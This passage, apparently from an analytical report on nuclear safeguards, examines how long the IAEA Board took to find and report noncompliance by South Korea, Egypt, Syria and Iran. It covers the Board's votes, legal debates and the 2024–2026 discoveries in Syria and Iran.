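ElBaradei told the Board orally on September 13 and in writing on November 11. The Board ended its discussion on November 26. That was 74 days after the oral report, almost as long as it had taken over Libya. In her summary, the chairman said the Board shared ElBaradei's view that the failures were "of serious concern", but the Board made no finding and sent no report to the Council.

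Goldschmidt considers South Korea's breaches clear noncompliance. The country had failed to declare nuclear material, experiments and the design of the facilities involved, and the activities were sensitive and lasted many years. He also doubts that the disclosure was as voluntary as it seemed. South Korea had refused to acknowledge the plutonium experiments in 1999, and in 2002 and 2003 it had turned down the agency's requests to visit its laser center. Heinonen told Findlay that the agency had been suspicious for up to a decade. Goldschmidt worried most about the precedent. Because the Board must report noncompliance, its failure to report South Korea could imply that breaches like these were not noncompliance, and Iran had already tried to exploit such inconsistencies.

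The Board gave its reasons in the chairman's summary. The quantities were not significant, nothing indicated that the experiments had continued, and South Korea had cooperated and taken corrective action. Board members also accepted the government's assurance that it had not known of the experiments. Peter Jenkins, the ambassador whom ElBaradei had telephoned about Libya, defends the decision in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible* (2010). He argues that the Board considers both whether a state has broken the rules and whether the breach has implications for international peace and security, because those are the Council's business. In South Korea's case, he says, the Board saw no such implications. He thinks later events proved it right, but concedes that a finding of noncompliance would have helped the system by setting a threshold low enough to include doubtful cases.

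Romania's case does not fit this argument well. In 1992 the Board reported a tenth of a gram of plutonium, although it threatened nobody and had been separated under a government that no longer existed. Ceaușescu's government was responsible for the Romanian experiment, while South Korea blamed its scientists, but that difference bears more on how serious a breach is than on whether there was one.

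Politics probably mattered as well. South Korea was taking part in the talks on North Korea's nuclear program, and it lobbied hard in Washington against being grouped with North Korea and Iran. American officials disagreed. Bolton suggested that a report to the Council could show that South Korea was not seeking weapons, and some suspected that he wanted to make it easier to report Iran. At the November meeting the American ambassador argued that the violation was not worth reporting. ElBaradei took this as support for his view that the Board need not report every breach, a view the United States had been disputing in the case of Iran.

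Goldschmidt proposed that the Board retroactively treat South Korea as it had treated Libya, with a finding of noncompliance, some praise and a report to the Security Council for information only. Judging by Libya's experience, this would do South Korea little harm. The United States had started to lift its sanctions on Libya within weeks of the report, and Libya took a seat on the Security Council in 2008. Goldschmidt also wanted a general rule that any special report on a state's safeguards would count as a report of noncompliance unless the Director General said otherwise.

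Goldschmidt wanted the same treatment for Egypt, the other case that ended without a finding of noncompliance. Agency staff discovered this case themselves in 2004, when they noticed references in scientific publications to nuclear work that Egypt had never declared. ElBaradei reported to the Board in February 2005 that Egypt had repeatedly failed to declare material and facilities, including 67 kilograms of a uranium compound and some fuel rods. The Board endorsed his report and took no further action. Egypt said that it had been unclear about its obligations and that much of the work was old and already published. Goldschmidt rejects publication as an excuse, because any state could then publish something about a secret experiment and call its failure to declare it an oversight. The agency declared the issues closed in its statement for 2008, although by then inspectors had also found particles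 of highly enriched uranium in Egypt. Two years later, according to Heinonen, the source of the particles was still unknown.

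## Syria, 2007 to 2011

The Board found Syria in noncompliance on June 9, 2011. That was 1,102 days after Director General ElBaradei first told the Board about the case, and about 1,370 days after Israel bombed the building at the center of it. North Korea's case took 38 days from first report to finding, and Libya's took 79. In Syria's case, nearly all the time passed before May 24, 2011, when ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, gave the Secretariat's own judgment of what the building had been. The Board made its finding 16 days later.

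| Date | Syria |
|---|---|
| First evidence | October 2007, when a research institute published satellite pictures of the site; the American briefing of the agency followed in late April 2008 |
| First report to the Board | June 2, 2008 |
| Finding | June 9, 2011 |
| Report to the Council | June 9, 2011 (the Board's decision); June 16 (the UN Secretary-General's letter) |
| First Council action | None |

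### Seven months before anyone told the agency

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, also called Al Kibar, in eastern Syria near the Euphrates. According to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear security, Israel kept officially silent in the following weeks, and Syria said little beyond complaining that its airspace had been violated. Most of what outsiders learned came from leaks by Israeli and American officials, who described a reactor modeled on North Korea's at Yongbyon. In October, the Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank in Washington, published satellite pictures of the site and cautiously supported the idea that it had held a reactor.

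Findlay considers this the most bizarre of the cases, because nobody directly involved wanted to bring it to the IAEA. Israel did not want to admit the attack, and Syria had probably broken its safeguards agreement. The Arab states stayed silent. The United States would normally have pursued such a case. It heard about the building from Israel in 2006 and concluded by 2007 that it was a reactor, but did not brief the agency until late April 2008. ElBaradei complained publicly and told an American under secretary of state that the delay made the agency "look like fools".

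The delay did more damage than the similar delay over Libya, because Libya's centrifuges still existed when inspectors arrived, but the building at Dair Alzour was gone by April 2008. If Israel or the United States had told the agency about the building before the bombing, inspectors could have asked to see it while it still stood. Syria might well have refused, but the Board would then have had a definite refusal to judge.

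The American briefing was also incomplete. According to the briefing, the reactor had not yet started operating and contained no nuclear material. At least two intelligence services supplied satellite images, and one of them provided evidence of a man at the site whom agency staff thought they recognized from dealings with North Korea. Israel never gave the agency the evidence behind its decision to bomb.

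### One visit to a razed site

ElBaradei told the Board about the allegation on June 2, 2008, a little over a month after the briefing. He had already discussed a visit with Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, who insisted that the building had been for making missiles.

Heinonen, then head of the Department of Safeguards, led a team to Syria from June 22 to 24, and the team spent one day at Dair Alzour. Syria let it into every building there "as a transparency measure", which presented the visit as a favor rather than a duty. But Syria had cleared away the remains of the bombed building and put up a new one in its place. It refused to show the inspectors the debris and gave them no documents to support the missile story. The agency also wanted to see three other locations that some governments had linked to the site. On July 3 it proposed dates for another visit,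 and Syria asked to postpone until it had made "the necessary arrangements". The agency did not return to Dair Alzour for 18 years.

The most useful result of the visit was that the samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. The particles fitted the allegation, because a reactor like the one at Yongbyon runs on natural uranium, but inspectors could not tell from them what they had been part of. Syria said they came from the Israeli bombs. This was not very convincing, because uranium munitions are normally made of depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium. Syria declined a meeting to discuss the results and complained that someone had leaked them to the press.

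ElBaradei gave the Board his first written report on November 19, 2008. Heinonen recalls in the UNIDIR paper that Board members disagreed on what to do, and they adopted no resolution. Syria had declared nothing at Dair Alzour that the agency could check, so the agency had to show what a building that no longer existed had been. In North Korea's case, by contrast, inspectors had taken measurements that contradicted the country's declaration of its plutonium.

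### The stalemate of 2009 and 2010

The Secretariat reported to the Board up to four times a year from 2009 onward. The Board's June 2011 resolution, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), lists ten earlier written reports and the decisive one of May 2011. Most of them contained little new information about Dair Alzour. Syria argued that it did not have to allow further access because the site was military. The agency offered to discuss "managed access", in which inspectors see what they need while the state shields its secrets, but without success. In the June 2009 report, ElBaradei mentioned large quantities of graphite and barium sulphate. Graphite slows neutrons in this type of reactor, and barium sulphate makes concrete a better shield against radiation. He also asked about a North Korean trading company and about scientific cooperation between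 Syria and North Korea. Syria's answers did not satisfy him.

The same report opened a second inquiry. Samples from a small research reactor in Damascus, which the agency inspected routinely, had unexpectedly also contained processed natural uranium. Syria eventually attributed the particles to experiments with yellowcake (uranium ore concentrate) and uranyl nitrate, a uranium compound it had not declared. It accepted an inspection of the reactor on November 17, 2009, and allowed an interview with one of the people involved, but did not answer the remaining questions. By February 2010 it was refusing another inspection, partly because key staff supposedly had to support its delegation at Board meetings.

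Heinonen would have called this refusal noncompliance, because Syria was turning inspectors away from a declared reactor, where their right to enter was not in doubt. But when Board members asked at a briefing on February 24 whether the refusal was a violation, the agency's legal adviser said only that a flat refusal would "not be consistent with safeguards obligations", and added that the two sides were discussing a new date. Heinonen complained afterward that "we had been handed a golden ticket", according to a leaked American cable that Findlay cites.

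In September 2010 Syria agreed to a plan of action for the Damascus questions. In April 2011 it let inspectors visit a plant at Homs where it had processed the yellowcake. The agency then concluded that Syria's explanation was "not inconsistent" with its own findings and went back to routine inspections of the reactor. The inquiry had taken almost two years and probably helped Syria delay, because the government could point to its cooperation on a minor matter while refusing to cooperate on the major one. Herman Nackaerts, a senior safeguards official, told American diplomats that this mix of cooperation and refusal was starting to look like Iran's behavior.

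The agency got little help from governments. ElBaradei wrote later that the United States and Britain seemed willing to let the case rest, and he suspected that the West did not want to alienate Syria while trying to draw it away from Iran. Developing countries on the Board wanted to talk about Israel. In September 2010 Egypt, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, asked Amano to assess how the bombing and Israel's lack of cooperation had hampered the investigation, and why nobody had satellite images of the site for the six weeks after the attack. The questions were reasonable, but the answers could not have shown what Syria had built.

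ElBaradei also appealed privately to President Bashar al-Assad through a Syrian businessman who had access to him. The reply was that Assad appreciated his efforts. ElBaradei noticed that it contained no denial that Dair Alzour had been a reactor.

### The special inspection that the agency never requested

The agency argued for more than two years about a special inspection, the obvious way to end the stalemate. Heinonen and others in the Secretariat favored one because the case had reached an impasse. After leaving the agency, Heinonen wrote that such challenges "should not be allowed to persist and become increasingly complicated". The Institute for Science and International Security also called for a special inspection, according to the report titles listed on its *Syria* page. At the Board's meeting in June 2009, Israel's ambassador implied that the agency was neglecting one of its tools.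 ElBaradei answered that Israel should be "deplored" for not bringing its suspicions to the agency when they first arose.

ElBaradei opposed a special inspection because he saw "no obvious legal basis" for requesting one. Findlay calls this reasoning odd, and it is hard to defend. By the end of 2008 Syria had withheld documents and debris and refused a second visit, so the agency could easily have found its information inadequate, as the rules require before a special inspection. Perhaps the best argument for ElBaradei's view is that safeguards apply to nuclear material, and even the Americans believed the reactor had contained none. But Syria also had to declare a reactor before building it, and the uranium particles suggested that undeclared material had been at the site.

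The practical objections were stronger. North Korea had refused the last special inspection the agency requested, and Syria would probably have done the same. The agency would then have needed the Board's support. According to ElBaradei, Western governments were pressing for the request, which is hard to reconcile with his complaint that the Americans and the British wanted the case to fade. The cables that Findlay quotes suggest that the governments were divided. The American ambassador thought in 2010 that the agency was heading "inexorably" toward a possible special inspection, while an adviser to the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, warned Amano that he could not "slay too many dragons at once", meaning Syria and Iran. Heinonen told the Americans that he would not believe governments would support a special inspection until he saw strong support for the routine inspection in Damascus.

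The dispute matters to how long the case took because even a refused request would have been useful. The Board could have based a finding on the refusal, roughly as it did with North Korea, without deciding what had been at the site. Syria had turned down only informal visits to Dair Alzour, which it could claim it had no duty to allow, so the agency had to prove that there had been a reactor, which took much longer. A request in early 2009 might have brought the finding forward by a year or two, if enough governments had been willing to vote for it.

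In 2020, Heinonen feared that the threshold for requesting a special inspection had become too high simply because nobody used the right.

### How the agency reached "very likely"

In late 2010 Amano wrote to Syria's foreign minister to ask for prompt access. When this failed too, he decided to judge the building on the evidence the agency already had. In his report of May 24, 2011, he concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared.

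The agency compared what it knew about the building with Syria's explanation and the American one. The building's features resembled those of a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor of the type and size alleged. They could not have been used to make missiles, and the layout of the surrounding infrastructure did not fit Syria's account either. The site had the electricity supply, low earthquake risk and cooling water, from the Euphrates, that such a reactor needs. The samples were evidence of nuclear work. There was also evidence of concealment. A photograph from a member state supported the claim that Syria had disguised the building's shape before the attack, and satellite images showed Syria removing or covering the remains afterward.

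None of these points would have been enough alone, because a site by a river with a power line could be many things, and a government might hide a missile factory as carefully as a reactor. Together they left little support for Syria's explanation. At least one experienced inspector disagreed. Yousry Abushady, an Egyptian who headed a different section of the Department of Safeguards, argued that a reactor there was "impossible". According to Findlay's sources, the department heard him out and overruled him. He says he resigned in protest.

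Much of this evidence, including the American information and the samples, dated from 2008. The Secretariat could probably have written a similar assessment in 2009, perhaps with slightly less confidence. It waited because it hoped that Syria would provide better evidence, and no rule limited how long it could wait. The agency did have to be careful. It could draw on only one visit, and a wrong accusation would have damaged it badly, only a few years after the failure to find the weapons that American and British intelligence had attributed to Iraq.

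### The vote

The agency did not publish the vote on the resolution, but diplomats who were in the room gave the count to reporters, and it appears in Naharnet's *IAEA Reports Syria to Security Council over Secret Reactor Claims*. Findlay gives the same figures with a full list of countries. Mongolia was absent from the vote.

| Vote | Members |
|---|---|
| In favor (17) | Australia, Belgium, Cameroon, Canada, Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Portugal, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States |
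| Against (6) | Azerbaijan, China, Ecuador, Pakistan, Russia, Venezuela |
| Abstained (11) | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, India, Jordan, Kenya, Niger, Peru, South Africa, Tunisia, Ukraine |

Hibbs (2011), in *The IAEA and Syria*, described the margin of the vote as nearly three to one, which is right not counting abstentions. Findlay calls it the agency's most divisive vote on noncompliance up to then.

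States that opposed the resolution or abstained had different reasons. Russia accepted that Syria might have done something wrong but argued that a site that "no longer exists" could not threaten international peace. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog by specialists, reported that some delegations from the Non-Aligned Movement were uneasy about the words "very likely" because they fell short of certainty that the building was a reactor. The blog also linked the Russian and Chinese votes to NATO's intervention in Libya that spring. Western governments had less reason to spare Assad after his forces began shooting protesters in March. This may have made it easier to put the resolution to a vote, though the timing of Amano's report seems a sufficient explanation.

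The Board based its finding on a narrow breach. Syria had built an undeclared reactor and had not given the agency the design information that its agreement required well before construction. The Board did not accuse Syria of diverting nuclear material or rely on its refusal to cooperate. It also did not use paragraph 19, which would have allowed it to say that it could not verify the absence of diversion. Former American and agency officials told *Arms Control Today* that it was new for the Board to act on a "best assessment" instead of definite proof. Though new, this fits the standard that Carlson proposes, the balance of probabilities, since "very likely" is well above "more likely than not".

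The finding did not gain inspectors access to Dair Alzour. In October 2011 Syria offered conditional access to the site but would not discuss the other locations. The Security Council took no action, and the inquiry made no further progress for over a decade.

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

In 2024, Assad's government let inspectors take samples at the three locations that the agency had wanted to see since 2008. Samples from one location contained a significant number of processed natural uranium particles. The Arms Control Association (2025) reported that some were consistent with the conversion of ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step toward making fuel. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In June 2025, the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised Director General Rafael Grossi unrestricted access, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Gains Access to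 Former Syrian Nuclear Sites*.

Inspectors did not reach Dair Alzour itself for another year. In a 2026 statement to the Board, the EU still only hoped that an inspection would soon be possible, and it pointed to the government's January 29 agreement with the Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led armed group.

On July 17, 2026, Syria wrote to the agency about an undeclared site and invited it to inspect. American diplomacy had helped bring this about. Axios' *U.S. brokers secret deal on clandestine Syrian nuclear site* (2026) described a deal over a storage site called "Site 99", which Israel had been watching for about two years. In August, Grossi and his inspectors went to Syria and found about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal at the undeclared site, 55 tons of it in fuel rods and the rest scrap and waste. Syria was also excavating Dair Alzour. Inspectors returned there on August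 29 and found that the digging had exposed cooling infrastructure "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor", according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

Grossi's report of September 1 confirmed that Syria had been building a reactor, which the agency had earlier called "very likely". It also established that the old government had failed to declare a plant that made the fuel and the place where the fuel was stored (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). The reactor was the gas-cooled graphite type that the agency had identified in 2011. A week later Grossi told reporters that it had been "almost completed" and that its design was very efficient for producing weapons material, but that its builders' intentions "cannot be judged". He also thought it very possible that the Syrian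 authorities had set off explosions of their own to hinder an investigation. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) reports these remarks.

The new evidence confirms the 2011 finding and shows that it understated the breach. The Board had found an undeclared reactor but not the 73 tons of undeclared nuclear material. Inspectors measured the uranium and saw the cooling system themselves, so the evidence does not depend on the word of the new government, which has good reasons to discredit Assad, much as Romania's did with Ceaușescu. If the Board had insisted on proof of this kind in 2011, it would have waited another 15 years.

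The discoveries also strengthen Heinonen's side of the argument over a special inspection. Inspectors found the uranium traces in 2024 at one of the locations Syria had kept closed since 2008, so the traces were very probably already there in 2009. According to the agency's 2026 report, Syria had used one of these locations to convert uranium or make fuel, and another in connection with "planned reprocessing activities".

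On September 9, 2026, the Board unanimously adopted a resolution ending the investigation, according to diplomats cited in *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (Liechtenstein, 2026). Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Jordan and Morocco had proposed the resolution. The vote came 54 days after Syria's letter. The agency had needed access and information far more than time for analysis, and once it had both, it could settle within weeks most of the questions it had been asking since 2008.

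Some questions remain open. Grossi said nobody had asked him to investigate North Korea's role further. The Institute for Science and International Security complained that the report did not supply the missing information about North Korea's cooperation or the full scope of the reactor and reprocessing project. Britain supported closing the case, but its representative told the Board there was "a wider story to be told" and asked for further updates on where the uranium had come from (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*).

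## Iran's two referrals, in 2006 and 2026

The Board reported North Korea, Libya and Syria to the Security Council on the same day it found them in noncompliance. With Iran, it twice made the finding but delayed the report. The first delay lasted 133 days, from September 2005 to February 2006, and the second lasted 454 days, from June 2025 to September 2026. Both times, governments on the Board hoped that Iran would cooperate to avoid being reported.

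| Date | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence | August 2002, when two undeclared sites became public | By 2019, uranium traces at undeclared locations |
| First report to the Board | June 6, 2003 (first written report) | Before June 19, 2020, when the Board first called on Iran to cooperate |
| Finding | September 24, 2005 | June 12, 2025 |
| Report to the Council | February 4, 2006 | September 9, 2026 |

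In the case referred in 2006, the IAEA's Board found Iran in noncompliance 841 days after the first written report. The delay would be longer if counted from any earlier oral briefing. In the case referred in 2026, the finding came at least 1,819 days after the Board learned of the problem, or almost five years, compared with three for Syria.

### Natanz and Arak

In August 2002 news emerged that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. The heavy water was apparently for a future reactor that could produce plutonium, according to a legal paper from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. Iran conceded that both plants existed and formally declared them in February 2003. Several governments had briefed the IAEA about possible undeclared work since the early 1990s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), but inspectors could not check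 the suspicions unless Iran let them into the sites.

ElBaradei sent the Board written reports in June, August and November 2003. The third, dated November 10, described at least nine instances of foreign assistance that Iran had not declared. According to NTI, it contained no conclusive evidence of a weapons program. A diplomat read excerpts to Reuters, and Dawn carried the story as *Tehran guilty of N-failures* (2003). In the excerpts, ElBaradei wrote that Iran had failed to meet its obligations "in a number of instances over an extended period of time", and that its policy of concealment had continued until the previous month.

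By November 2003, the Board therefore had what it needed to find Iran in noncompliance. Four months later, it found Libya in noncompliance 19 days after a similar report.

### Why the Secretariat stopped writing "non-compliance"

Findlay notes that until 2003, Directors General had used the word "non-compliance" in every case, and the Board had followed their lead. ElBaradei did not use it for Iran. The United States wanted him to, because the Statute seems to make a report to the Security Council automatic once the Director General uses the word, while France, Germany and the United Kingdom were trying to negotiate a settlement with Iran.

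The agency's lawyers told ElBaradei that "non-compliance", "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing, and left the choice of words to him. So in the November report he wrote of Iran's "breaches of its obligation to comply", and the Board used the same language in its resolution.

If the terms mean the same thing, the change should not have affected the timing, and in Libya's case it did not. The change may have mattered a little in Iran's case, because the word would have made it more awkward for the Board to delay a decision. But most members did not want a finding that month, and the Board could have declined to make one whatever ElBaradei had written.

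The Secretariat continued to avoid calling Iran's conduct noncompliance. In December 2015, Amano's final assessment of Iran's past weapons work mentioned neither noncompliance nor breaches, although it recorded that Iran had not cooperated enough to resolve certain concerns. In 2026 Grossi still called the loss of access in Iran "a matter of proliferation concern and of compliance".

### A finding postponed for 22 months

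On October 21, 2003, Iran reached an understanding with European ministers in Tehran, offering to suspend all enrichment and reprocessing and to apply an additional protocol provisionally. Jenkins, the former British ambassador, defends the Board's response in his article for the Arms Control Association. He says the Board made "a conscious political decision" to endorse the outcome of the talks instead of finding Iran in noncompliance, and that almost all members were content with this.

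The United States had wanted the Board to report Iran to the Security Council, but on November 26 it accepted a resolution that both countries could claim as a success. According to PBS (2003), the American ambassador said the Board had "acknowledged Iran's past behavior as non-compliance", while the Iranian foreign ministry called the resolution proof of Iran's transparency. ElBaradei said the resolution sent a "serious and ominous message" about any future failures.

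An international commission on nuclear disarmament complained in 2009 that the Board had delayed its finding by nearly three years and put the agency's credibility at risk. Jenkins objects that the Board acted less than two years after its November 2003 session. Both counts are defensible, because the finding came 22 months after that session and just over three years after the news about Natanz.

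The postponement benefited the inspectors. Iran applied its additional protocol from December 2003 to February 2006, which gave them wider access than its safeguards agreement alone, according to the IAEA report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (Grossi, 2026). But Iran also had other reasons to cooperate, since it was negotiating with the Europeans and American troops had just invaded neighboring Iraq, so it is hard to say how much of the access was due to the Board's restraint.

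The arrangement broke down in August 2005, when Iran restarted uranium conversion, the step that produces the gas for centrifuges. On September 24 the Board found Iran in noncompliance by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions. ElBaradei opposed the finding. Jenkins recalls that he "made no secret of his self-assigned mission" to save the member states from making it, and thinks Iran would very probably have escaped a finding if the decision had been ElBaradei's. Taking the decision away from governments would therefore not necessarily have sped it up.

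### The first held-back report

The September resolution contained two findings that called for a report to the Security Council. The Board found Iran in noncompliance under Article XII.C of the Statute. It also found that Iran's record raised questions within the Council's competence, and Article III.B.4 requires the agency to notify the Council of such questions. Neither article sets a deadline, and the Board decided to address the timing at a later, unspecified session. According to Jenkins, the Board used this gap in the Statute to put pressure on Iran.

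The pressure did not work for long, and in January 2006 Iran resumed enrichment research at Natanz. On February 4 the Board voted 27 to three, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Iran stopped applying the additional protocol the same month.

Delaying the finding thus seems to have achieved more than delaying the report. While the Board delayed the finding, Iran kept its enrichment work largely suspended and let inspectors in under the protocol. After the finding but before the report, it restarted the research that the governments most wanted to stop. It kept applying the protocol until the Board carried out its threat to report it, which suggests that the threat had some value. But reporting Iran ended the access that the delay had protected.

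### Uranium at three places Iran never declared

The 2006 report led to years of Council resolutions and sanctions, most of which ended under Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers. As part of the settlement, the Board closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work. But by 2019, the agency was asking Iran to explain particles of processed uranium at places where it had declared no nuclear activity.

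The IAEA Board summarized the dispute over three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, in its resolution of June 12, 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*. The agency had concluded that all three were part of an undeclared, organized program that Iran ran until the early 2000s, and that Iran kept leftover nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. The agency does not know where those items went after they left the site. It also could not tell whether Iran had used up the material from the three places, mixed it with declared stocks or kept it outside safeguards. Iran insisted that it had declared everything, but the agency did not find its explanations technically credible. The Board accused Iran of "sanitizing locations" before inspectors could examine them.

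Between June 2020 and November 2024, the Board adopted five resolutions calling on Iran to cooperate. It also decided that Iran's cooperation was "essential and urgent", the wording it had used for North Korea in February 1993. The Board found North Korea in noncompliance 35 days after that decision, but took years to reach the same finding on Iran.

This stage ended quickly. On May 31, 2025, Grossi sent the Board a comprehensive assessment of the unresolved questions, and the Board found Iran noncompliant 12 days later. The vote was 19 to three, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). The Board had also acted on Syria about two weeks after the Director General put an overall judgment in writing.

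The Board made the same two findings as in 2005 and added a third, under paragraph 19 of the safeguards agreement, that the agency could not verify the absence of diversion. It then said it would "address the timing and content" of the report later. The resolution calls this report "required" under Article XII.C but only "provided for" in paragraph 19, which is close to Carlson's reading of the two texts. The Board accepted the duty to report but treated the date as its own choice.

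The sponsors were France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a joint statement in September 2026, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026), they said that the Board had "deferred its statutory reporting obligation" to give Iran time to change course. American and Iranian officials were also holding talks in June 2025, which the Board supported in the resolution.

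### The attack the next day

On the day of the finding, Iran notified the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate inspection. Israel attacked Iran the next morning, and the agency canceled the visit. The United States bombed three nuclear facilities on June 22, and Israel's attacks continued until June 24. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

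Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. By an IAEA yardstick, this was enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of such material within a month. By the end of July 2025, it was telling Iran that the check on this uranium was overdue.

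Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on September 9, 2025, on how inspections would resume at all declared facilities. Inspectors had already returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August, and in October and November they visited several facilities in Tehran that the attacks had not damaged. On November 20 the Board adopted a resolution demanding information about the uranium and access to it, but still did not report Iran to the Security Council. Iran canceled the Cairo agreement the same day. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, writes that the resolution prompted the cancellation. Araghchi said that the Americans and Europeans had "killed" the agreement, according to Iran Daily's *Tehran decries IAEA’s ‘illegal’ resolution, vows countermeasures*.

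Inspections continued, however. By late February 2026, Iran had given inspectors access at least once since the attacks to every undamaged facility that contained nuclear material, but to none of the damaged ones, according to Grossi's February 27 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2026). Satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but the agency could not find out what the vehicles were doing.

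On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and began a longer war. The agency stopped its inspections for a second time. Its inspectors went back once, to Bushehr from June 1 to 3, and then had no access to any declared facility for the rest of the summer.

| Board meeting | What the Board did about the report | Votes for, against, abstaining | Access before the next meeting in the table |
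|---|---|---|---|
| June 12, 2025 | Made the finding and left the report for later | 19, 3, 11 | Bushehr, from late August |
| September 2025 | Deferred it | No resolution | Seven of the 13 undamaged facilities by November |
| November 20, 2025 | Demanded access but did not report | 19, 3, 12 | The other undamaged facilities with nuclear material |
| March 2026 | Deferred it | No resolution | Bushehr only |
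| June 10, 2026 | Recalled the finding but did not report | 21, 3, 10 | None |
| September 9, 2026 | Reported Iran | 23, 3, 8 | |

### Which resolution found noncompliance

Sources disagree on when the IAEA found Iran in noncompliance in the second case. *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), in the Arms Control Association's journal *Arms Control Today*, dates the finding to June 2026, while the Associated Press and Reuters date it to June 2025.

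In its resolution of June 12, 2025, the Board "finds" that Iran's failures constitute noncompliance. In its resolution of June 10, 2026, the Board only "recalls" this finding and makes no new one under Article XII.C. It regrets that Iran has not remedied its noncompliance and says, as it had a year before, that it "will stand ready" to take up the report. The 2026 resolution has the same title as Grossi's report of that month, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

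In June 2026 the Board listed the lack of access to Iran's declared uranium among the ways in which Iran had failed to remedy its noncompliance, so the resolution can be mistaken for a finding about the period after the attacks. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) describes both resolutions as containing findings. Counting from June 2026 would reduce the delay from 454 days to 91.

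In the third resolution, on September 9, 2026, the Board asked Grossi to send the Security Council and the General Assembly the new resolution, the two earlier ones and his latest report, according to IntelliNews. China, Russia and Niger voted against it. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) adds that one member could not vote because it was behind on its dues. The Board closed Syria's case the same day.

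### Iran's objections and the sponsors' reply

Iran denies that it was ever in noncompliance. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that what the Board called noncompliance resulted from the American and Israeli attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told the Board that safe access to the damaged sites was "materially impossible". He also called the resolution a "political tool" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In a joint statement with Russia and China, Iran said the decision to report it "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicizing a technical matter.

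The sponsors answered in a second statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). They conceded that safety concerns had affected the agency's work. But they cited its view that no technical or nuclear safety reason currently kept inspectors out of the damaged sites, and said the agency could resume work at short notice. They added that no circumstances allow a state to suspend its safeguards agreement. Grossi had similarly written to Iran in February that its cooperation could not depend on the removal of threats.

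The dates contradict Iran's first argument. The Board made its finding the day before the first attack, and the finding concerned uranium traces that the agency had been investigating since 2019. The sponsors also have the better case on the legal basis. Under the Statute, the Board "shall report" noncompliance, and nothing in the Statute cancels that duty if other states later bomb the country.

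The argument about access is stronger. The agency itself twice stopped its inspections because of the attacks, and one of the sponsors was at war with Iran when it asked the Board to condemn the lack of inspections. In the week of the vote, the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers. An Iranian official could reasonably doubt that it was safe to open a bombed tunnel, or that information about the uranium inside would stay with the agency in Vienna.

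But Iran also withheld information that required no visit to a bombed site. It did not send the agency the report on the uranium and the damaged facilities that its safeguards agreement requires without delay, and it did not give the exact location of the new plant at Isfahan. In February 2026, before the second round of attacks, the agency offered to examine the plant's design information in an office in Tehran, but Iran still did not provide it.

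### Whether waiting won any cooperation

Iran signed the Cairo agreement while the report was pending, and inspectors returned to all the undamaged facilities that held nuclear material. The sponsors were therefore too sweeping when they told the Board in September 2026 that its patience had "not led to improved cooperation and compliance from Iran". They were asking for votes to end the delay, so they had little reason to emphasize this cooperation.

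Even so, the threat of a report probably did little to bring about these inspections. In September 2025 Iran was also trying to stop the Council's old sanctions from returning under the 2015 deal, which was a much greater danger to it than a report. The sanctions returned on September 28. From then on, the Board was threatening to report Iran to a Council that had already reimposed its sanctions and, from November, was receiving Grossi's reports on Iran anyway. Any new sanctions would have needed the consent of Russia and China. Inspections of undamaged sites continued for five months after the old sanctions returned, which also suggests that Iran had other motives for allowing them.

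The delay won no concessions on the main issues. Iran did not explain the uranium traces that had led to the finding, let inspectors check its highly enriched uranium, or open any of its damaged enrichment plants. It might have refused even if the Board had reported it on June 12, 2025, because the attack began the next day and changed what Iran had to fear. The 2026 case is therefore a poor test of whether delaying a report wins concessions in peacetime. The 2006 case is a better test, and in that case the Board got its main concessions before it had made a finding.

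The report did not lead to access either. After the vote, Iran's president said the country would accept verification only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

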